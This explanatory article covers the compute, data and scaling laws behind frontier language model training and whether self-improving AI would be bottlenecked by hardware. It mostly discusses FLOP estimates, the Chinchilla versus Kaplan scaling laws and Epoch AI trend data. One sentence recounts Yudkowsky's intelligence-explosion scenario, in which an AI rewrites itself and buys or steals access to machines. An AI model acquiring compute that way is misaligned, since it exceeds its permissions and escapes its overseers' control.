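# The Resources Needed to Train Frontier Language Models, and Whether Self-Improving AI Would Need Ever More Compute

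## Training compute, data and the question of takeoff

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. With further training it also answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable ones, called frontier models. Training each generation has taken far more computation and data than training the one before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, finds that the computation used to train new models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved.

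These companies now use their models to help build the next ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of its merged code. A system that could do all of the work might build a better system, which would then do the next round better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Its length depends partly on the resources needed to make each new model.

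### How a language model is made

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion of them, according to the lecture notes *Computational Foundations*. The model splits a text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It then uses the parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start as random values, and training adjusts them.

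In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software compares them with the text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. The average error of the predictions is called the loss. According to *Pre-Training at Scale*, course material from the Technical University of Berlin, pretraining typically uses trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, and thousands of chips that run for weeks to months. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation.

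Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into a useful assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Salvaggio describes the kind of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in mathematics and coding, in which the model writes out attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the next round of training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. Writing these attempts also takes computation, so post-training adds to the total compute used.

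After release, a model's parameters stay fixed. Running the model is called inference, and it uses compute for every token that a user sends or receives. Pretraining, post-training, inference and research all run on the same kinds of chips, so a company that gives more chips to one has fewer for the others.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. For pretraining a simple rule gives a good estimate:

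training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available models, splits the 6 in the same way.

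If developers train on the same data more than once, the estimate is multiplied by the number of passes, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, which can be far smaller than the total. The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once.

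The rule is still accurate enough. Epoch AI counted, layer by layer, the operations used to train the original transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, and got 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, based on the roughly 150 million parameters the model used in arithmetic and the 7.5 billion tokens it processed.

Now take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

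6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than a million times the training compute of the 2017 transformer. The length of the run is the total compute divided by the speed of the hardware. If the developer has 20,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and the run takes about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. A chip with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second sustains less than that because it spends much of its time waiting for memory and for other chips. Epoch AI puts typical use in large training runs at 30 to 50% of the peak.

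Developers often don't disclose the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D). Outsiders then estimate training compute from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed utilization rate, and the results can be rough. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, relies on secondhand reports. Epoch gives estimates of this kind a 90% range from about a thirtieth of the stated figure to about thirty times it.

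Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Once the example model is trained, the same 20,000 chips could process up to 40 million tokens a second with it. That is enough to run 400,000 copies at once, each at 100 tokens a second. The true number would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. Still, anyone who can afford to train a model can afford to run a great many copies of it, and if the model can do research, those copies could do the work of a very large research staff.

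### Effective compute

Raw FLOP do not tell the whole story, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer of them. An efficiency gain is a change in algorithm or data that reaches the same result with less training compute. Effective compute combines the hardware and the methods in one number:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gains since a reference date

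If training methods have become three times as efficient since the reference date, the example run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training an equally capable model with the old methods would have taken three times as many chips or three times as long. A developer can raise effective compute tenfold by using ten times the hardware, methods ten times as efficient, or a combination of the two. Using a single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

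*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly models the amount of AI labour as the compute devoted to it multiplied by how efficiently AI uses that compute. So with better methods, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then look for still better methods.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve machines in this way is older than language models. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*,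 a collection of excerpts on organism.earth, includes his forecast that it was more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

The argument depends on repetition, as Forethought points out. A first system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than the last at designing successors. Later writers have mostly accepted that such a loop is possible but disagreed about its strength. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, questioned the word "unquestionably" by asking about returns: how much additional ability does a system gain when it uses its ability to improve itself? If each round yields less than the last, the process can die out.

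*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. Good's famous passage is about design and contains no premise about the resources needed for building. A better design for a language model is a few files of code and a plan for the data, but it becomes a better model only after a training run like the one above, or a much larger one.

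### The objection from rising cost

A sceptic can start from exactly this gap.

1. Each generation of frontier models has needed several times more training compute than the last.
2. A successor designed by an AI would be one more generation, so it too would need several times more.
3. The world's stock of chips, and of the power stations and data centres that keep them running, grows slowly, because people have to build it.
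4. A self-improving system would therefore finish its design quickly and then wait for hardware, and the takeoff could go no faster than the construction of hardware.

If every successor needed ten times the training compute of its predecessor and nothing else changed, the sequence of models would stall within a few steps, however clever the designer. The first model in the example run took 13 days on 20,000 chips. On the same chips, its successor would take 130 days, the next more than three and a half years, and the one after that about 36 years. To keep each run to 13 days, the developer would need 200,000 chips, then 2 million, then 20 million.

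Yudkowsky, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, called an older version of the objection the "intelligence fizzle". On that view, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only the logarithm of w. Reinvesting the gain then adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 and the second raises this to 6.915.

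Thorstad (2024) makes a similar argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, supported by a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had risen only linearly. How discouraging this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point increase in the gap between two players multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. There is no agreed scale for the ability to do AI research, and the survey doesn't show whether to expect linear or exponential gains there.

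### Three claims inside the objection

The objection that hardware would set the pace of AI self-improvement combines three claims: final training runs will need more chips, power and data; the experiments before them will too; and the supply of these resources will grow slowly. Slow supply alone would not delay an AI that could train better successors with the compute it already had and work out how to do so without more experiments. The objection therefore needs the third claim and at least one of the first two. Evidence against the claim about final runs may not be enough to refute it, because experiments could still need more resources.

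**The final run.** The claim about the final training run is that a clearly better successor needs much more physical compute than its predecessor, even after the AI has improved the methods. The 36-year wait above assumed that methods stayed constant. Suppose instead that a successor needs ten times the effective compute. On the original chips, the run takes 130 days with no efficiency gain, about 33 days with a fourfold gain, and 13 days with a tenfold gain, the same as the original run. Whether the claim holds depends on how large the efficiency gains are and how long they last. The history of rising training compute is not enough to settle this alone, because developers had money to spend and adopted larger runs and better methods together. It doesn't show how much they could have achieved with better methods on a fixed number of chips.

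**Experiments.** Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method is better. Experiment compute is the compute used for these tests. A trial one hundredth the size of the example run uses 9 × 10²² FLOP, so a hundred trials use as much compute as the run itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research showing that most of AI companies' research and development compute goes into producing data and into internal research, rather than into final training runs.

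The dispute is over what happens when research labour becomes abundant but compute does not. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames this as a question of whether the two are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, like bakers and ovens, adding researchers without adding compute produces little extra progress, and self-improvement stalls. If they are substitutes, researchers can make do with fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to a fast takeoff, but does not find it convincing. The Interconnects blog essay *Lossy self-improvement*, by contrast, expects the final bottleneck to be the time needed to run experiments and the intuition of a few top researchers.

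Some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer and the mixture of experts, help only in large models, according to the notes to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). An AI limited to small experiments might therefore also test the next such idea and discard it.

The last claim is that the supply of chips, power and data cannot grow as fast as a self-improving system would need. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Thorstad adds mining, capital equipment and electricity generation to these sources of delay, and observes that a single step that is hard to speed up can hold up the whole process.

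*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the limit by comparing the compute that a given ability requires with the compute that chips, power, cooling and data centres can support. In its example, superhuman AI needs a hundred times the compute of human-level AI, and the available compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. The hundredfold increase would then take about 18 years, compared with about three at the 4.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for training runs. However, training runs grew mainly through higher spending, and the total supply of compute may not grow as fast.

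A developer short of chips for training can sometimes move them from inference or rent more instead of waiting for a factory to make them. In Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to existing machines, with no new chip factories at the start.

Training data is also in limited supply. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, supposes that developers already train on a tenth of all books and of the internet. If steady improvement takes exponentially more data, the other nine tenths would bring only a small improvement. The tenth is a guess, and companies can also use models to generate training data, which replaces some of the need for existing data with a need for compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a shortage of data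 would slow a takeoff without stopping it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the delay would begin earlier, because an AI first needs data to learn how to research new models.

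## Scaling laws: why each further gain takes more compute

Scaling laws explain much of the growth in training compute that the objection from rising cost is based on. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs, and in every such formula the loss falls more slowly as compute grows.

At each point in a test text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus sign dropped. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

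### Two studies, two recommendations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors were not limiting. In a power law, each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Ten times the compute, optimally allocated, multiplied it by 0.89, and at that rate halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the study both made progress predictable and put diminishing returns into a formula.

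Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

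Two years later a team at DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
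- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too few tokens, so the best size lies at the bottom of a valley.
- They fitted one formula to all the results.

All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as much of each. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but was a quarter of the size. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

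Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and the earlier study had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They first copied the 2020 set-up and found that the best model size grew as the 0.84 power of compute. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

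| Correction | Power of compute at which the best model size grows |
|---|---|
| 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup, in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The schedule mattered little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. The 2020 study had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but almost none of a large one. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 results using small models and leaving out the embedding parameters, they got powers of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 published in 2020. Flaws that mattered only in small runs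 had led the industry to build oversized models.

### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is still the standard one:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model reliably predict which name a novelist will give a character. A / Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B / Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The last two terms add up to the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

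The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked them against the results of 240 runs, which they read off a graph in the original study. The constants fitted these results poorly because the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed, and because the paper had rounded the exponents too much. The published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, and a best ratio of about 20.

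With the new constants, the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| Model | E | A / Nᵃ | B / Dᵇ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from having too little training data. A model with a better balance between size and training data could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls this kind of saving a compute multiplier.

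### What one more halving costs

The formula also shows how fast the loss falls when a developer always chooses the best split. Training compute is C = 6ND, so at a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower A / Nᵃ by about a%, and the missing tokens raise B / Dᵇ by about b%. At the best split these two effects cancel:

a × (A / Nᵃ) = b × (B / Dᵇ)

The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, and halving the reducible loss means halving both. Halving A / Nᵃ takes 2^(1/a) times the parameters, and halving B / Dᵇ takes 2^(1/b) times the tokens. Compute has to grow by the product of the two. In general:

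L − E is proportional to C⁻ᵍ, where g = ab / (a + b)

| Fit | g | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Parameters needed to halve it | Tokens needed to halve it | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |

Each further halving of reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so three in a row take about 120,000 times the compute on the newer fit and 760,000 times on the older one. If the methods stay the same, halving it at a steady pace takes exponentially growing compute, which is the mathematical basis of the objection from rising compute needs.

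If a developer can't get more chips, a run with half the reducible loss of the 13-day example, at the best split in both cases, would take 21 months on the newer fit and more than three years on the older one. If compute instead grows 4.4-fold a year, as it has since 2010, a halving takes 2.6 years on the newer fit and 3 years on the older one, so the choice of fit matters much less.

### How reliable the forecasts are

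Differences of less than 0.1 in the exponents nearly double the estimated compute needed for a halving. The newer fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent. A halving takes about 40 times the compute if both exponents are one standard error higher, and about 61 times if both are one standard error lower.

Long extrapolations are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set, a range that a single fitted curve does not show.

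Forecasts of the loss itself can still be very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, built a set of them called Delphi. According to the documentation for one of these models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast in advance for its largest run, of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the final loss.

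The two results fit together because the curve is so flat. Around Chinchilla's scale, lowering the loss by 1% takes about twice the compute. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, yet far off about how much compute it takes to reach a given loss. Estimating the compute needed for a successor depends on the second kind of forecast.

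Forecast accuracy also depends on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for seven large Delphi runs. The average error in predicted loss was 0.149 for the standard formula, 0.018 for the Marin team's own forecast, and 0.009 for a machine-learning model trained to correct the formula's errors.

Some of the error comes from the formula itself, which treats parameters and data as if each worked independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it goes wrong when a model has far too much or too little data for its size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

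L = E + (A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ)ᵏ

On the team's own runs at Meta, the new formula cut the average error for three much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Farseer, an existing set of runs, the error in the same test barely fell, from 2.5% to 2.3%, although the new formula did better on less distant forecasts.

The new formula also changed the estimated floor, E, which fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss can fall to almost nothing. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a fixed floor from a term that shrinks very slowly. Halving the reducible loss on Farseer takes about 230 times the compute under the standard formula and about 15,000 times under the new one. But nearly all of the loss counts as reducible under the new formula, so halving it is a far bigger improvement. Figures like 49 and 91 are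 therefore hard to interpret without the value of E that goes with them.

### A separate curve for each method

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes when developers add compute and change nothing else. *Universal scaling law* (2026) lists studies that found such laws for many kinds of data, model designs and optimizers. A better method or cleaner data changes the constants in the law. The laws therefore imply that a successor needs several times more compute only if its designer keeps the old methods.

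New methods could lower the curve or make it steeper. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) presents a theory in which the exponents hardly depend on the data. According to the theory, the loss falls with the one-third power of training time because of how training works. The coefficients, such as A and B, remain unexplained. The theory agrees well with results from Pythia, an open family of models, though these cover a limited range of sizes. If it is right, a better method reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor, but each further halving of the loss still multiplies that compute by as much as before. A self-improving AI would then need a steady stream of new methods to keep its compute use level.

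Mixture-of-experts models are the best-studied example of a design that reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Their extra parameters add capacity but almost no computation per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law with an added term for sparsity, a measure of how much of the network each token skips. At every compute budget tested, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. These budgets count only arithmetic, not the memory that the chips need to store all the parameters.

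Earlier results were less favourable. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which the gains faded above 256 experts and sparse models had an advantage only up to a certain scale. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that one such study trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have made the benefit look too small. Later studies also varied the number of tokens and found that, even with the same memory, sparse models can beat dense ones, which use every parameter for every token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents.

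### Loss and ability

Scaling laws predict loss, but the debate over takeoff is about what a system can do. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's, yet its accuracy on MMLU was 7.6 percentage points higher.

A small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in ability because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy to predict or unpredictable. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.002. A model can also lower its loss by getting better at guessing names and phrasing, without becoming a better researcher.

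*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports on more than 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. The models learned individual tokens in steps, at different times, and these many steps added up to a smooth overall loss curve. Average loss can therefore fall steadily while a model makes sudden progress on a particular skill.

Test scores follow their own trends. *Universal scaling law* cites work that extends the laws to accuracy and to the share of problems solved, both on logarithmic scales, and Marin forecasts scores on MMLU and on tests of coding and school mathematics. These forecasts help a developer plan a training run, but they don't show how much the loss must fall before a model is clearly better at AI research. A developer therefore can't use them to work out how much compute a successor would need. If a small drop is enough, the large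 amount of compute needed to halve the loss matters much less.

### Training past the optimum

Developers no longer follow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the figures for 257 pretrained models:

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
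| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A smaller model uses less compute for every token it reads or writes, so training one for longer than the formula recommends can save compute overall. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the case for longer training is stronger when users have the model attempt each problem many times, because every attempt uses compute.

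The example run, with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used 150 tokens per parameter. By the newer fit, a model with about 220 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a third less training compute, but running it would take 2.2 times as much compute per token. After about 12 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total, including training. The same 20,000 chips could process that many tokens in about four days at full speed.

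Some of the compute in recent training runs has therefore gone toward making models cheaper to run rather than toward lowering loss. A company that planned to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model as researchers would have good reason to do the same.

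## How training compute and cost have grown since 2010

The growth rate of 4.4-fold a year comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch AI took the notable models published since 2010, kept the 428 with a date and an estimate of training compute, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a well-known test, has historical importance, or is widely cited or used. The published regression gives 4.7-fold a year rather than 4.4, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

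The first language model in these data, from Johns Hopkins University in September 2010, used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or nine billion times as much. Researchers keep publishing small models, so most models fall far below the record for their time, and publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in training compute.

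### The largest language models

A successor to a frontier model would be among the largest models of its time, so growth in the training compute of the largest models matters more for takeoff than growth across all models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that this compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

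Training compute that grows 5-fold a year increases 3,125-fold in five years. At 4-fold a year the increase is 1,024-fold, and at 6-fold a year it is 7,776-fold, so a modest uncertainty about the yearly rate leads to a large uncertainty about the total.

The record for training compute has risen a little more slowly than the trend of 5-fold a year. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, it grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, it would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI had forecast that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if growth continued at 4-fold a year, but the first model to do so in its data was Grok 3, in February 2025.

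Among the ten largest models of any kind, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small compared with existing hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. These estimates also exclude two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because they used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including both lowers the estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

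Language models went through a similar change about two years later. Training compute for the ten largest grew much faster than 5-fold a year until mid-2020, when GPT-3 brought language models level with the largest models in other fields, and about 5-fold a year after that. If the explanation for 2018 is right, very fast growth is possible only while training runs are small compared with the available hardware, which frontier runs no longer are.

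### Estimating what developers do not disclose

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. One developer, Inflection, had announced the figure for its model outright. For several others Epoch AI could multiply parameters by tokens, or chips by training time. Where it had none of these, it worked backward from test scores:

1. It collected scores on tests such as MMLU for models whose training compute it knew.
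2. For each test it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because better methods raise scores without more compute.
3. It read off the compute that each score of the undisclosed model implied and took the median.

To see how well this works, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was almost five times too high. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

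The method fails for reasoning models because they use extra compute while they answer, so their scores no longer reflect training compute in the same way. Many of the best models since late 2024 are reasoning models, and there can be very little evidence about their training compute. Epoch AI based its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly on guesses about how much larger it was than Anthropic's earlier models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI started from comments that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

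Epoch AI's lists sometimes give different training compute figures for the same model. One list has GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times the compute of GPT-4. Another has it at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or ten times.

Errors like this distort the growth rate less than they distort the estimate for any one model. If the estimate for the last model in a five-year series were three times too high, a true growth rate of 4-fold a year would look like 5-fold. Random errors partly cancel across dozens of models, but a shared bias would not, and Epoch AI assumes there is none.

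The definition of training compute is also uncertain. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute that went into the large model should count toward the smaller one's total.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The table below uses Epoch AI's compute estimates. Where the number of parameters is public, the token counts follow from the 6 × N × D rule. The last column prices every model at about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the rate implied by Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4. The developers of the older models paid a higher rate because their chips did less computation per dollar.

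| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Cost at Grok 4's price per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 trillion | $0.3 million |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 trillion | $2.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed | $21 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15.6 trillion | $37 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | undisclosed | $210 million |
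| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | undisclosed | $340 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | undisclosed | $490 million |

Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times the compute of GPT-3. It had only 2.3 times as many parameters but was trained on more than 50 times as many tokens. Most of the additional compute therefore went into training on more text, as expected after the Chinchilla results.

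### Whether a larger run has followed

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it is probably no longer the largest. If the record had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre that trains the Grok models, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days and complete a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eleven weeks.

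Developers are unlikely to give a whole site to one run, though. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The site also supplies computing power to Anthropic under agreements covering about 325,000 chips. Musk had planned to release the 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but xAI had still not released it in early December.

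Parameter counts alone are not enough to estimate training compute, so Grok 4 remains the largest run with a published estimate, and the size of the largest run of 2026 is unknown.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for large models since 2018:

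| Source of growth | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is calculated from its logarithm. Their product is 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because each trend covers a somewhat different set of models. Developers have also learned to use more of their chips' peak speed. Among 22 models with data, the share used in training rose about 1.1-fold a year, but that sample is too small to justify a fourth row in the table.

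Developers now train models on far more chips than they did in 2016. Google trained a model on 800 chips that year, and Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). A year later, xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练*, 2026).

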